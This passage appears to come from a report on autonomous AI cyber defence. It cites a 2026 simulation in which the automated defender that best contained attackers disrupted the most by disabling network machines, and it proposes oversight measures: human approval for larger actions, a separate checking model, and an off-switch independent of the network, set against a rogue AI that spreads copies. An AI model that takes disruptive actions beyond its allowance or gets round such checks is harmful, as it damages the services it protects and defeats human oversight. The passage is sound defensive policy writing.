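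Automatic decisions can also cause disruption. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026) compared automated defenders in 134 simulated attacks. The one that best limited the attacker's damage also caused the most disruption, because it disabled more of the network. A different version did best overall by letting the attacker do somewhat more harm but keeping more machines running. Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout said of Britain's plan, in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, that a wrong defensive action in hospitals and industrial plants can be as disruptive as an attack.

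A government could let its defensive AI act alone where mistakes do little harm and are easy to undo, such as blocking one network address for an hour, and require a person's approval for anything larger. It could also use an unrelated model to check the defensive AI's work, and keep a way to switch that AI off that doesn't depend on the network it protects. These limits would slow the defensive AI down, but the delay would matter least in the early stage, when a rogue AI has few copies and investigators need help reading evidence more than they need a program that can act against the rogue AI.
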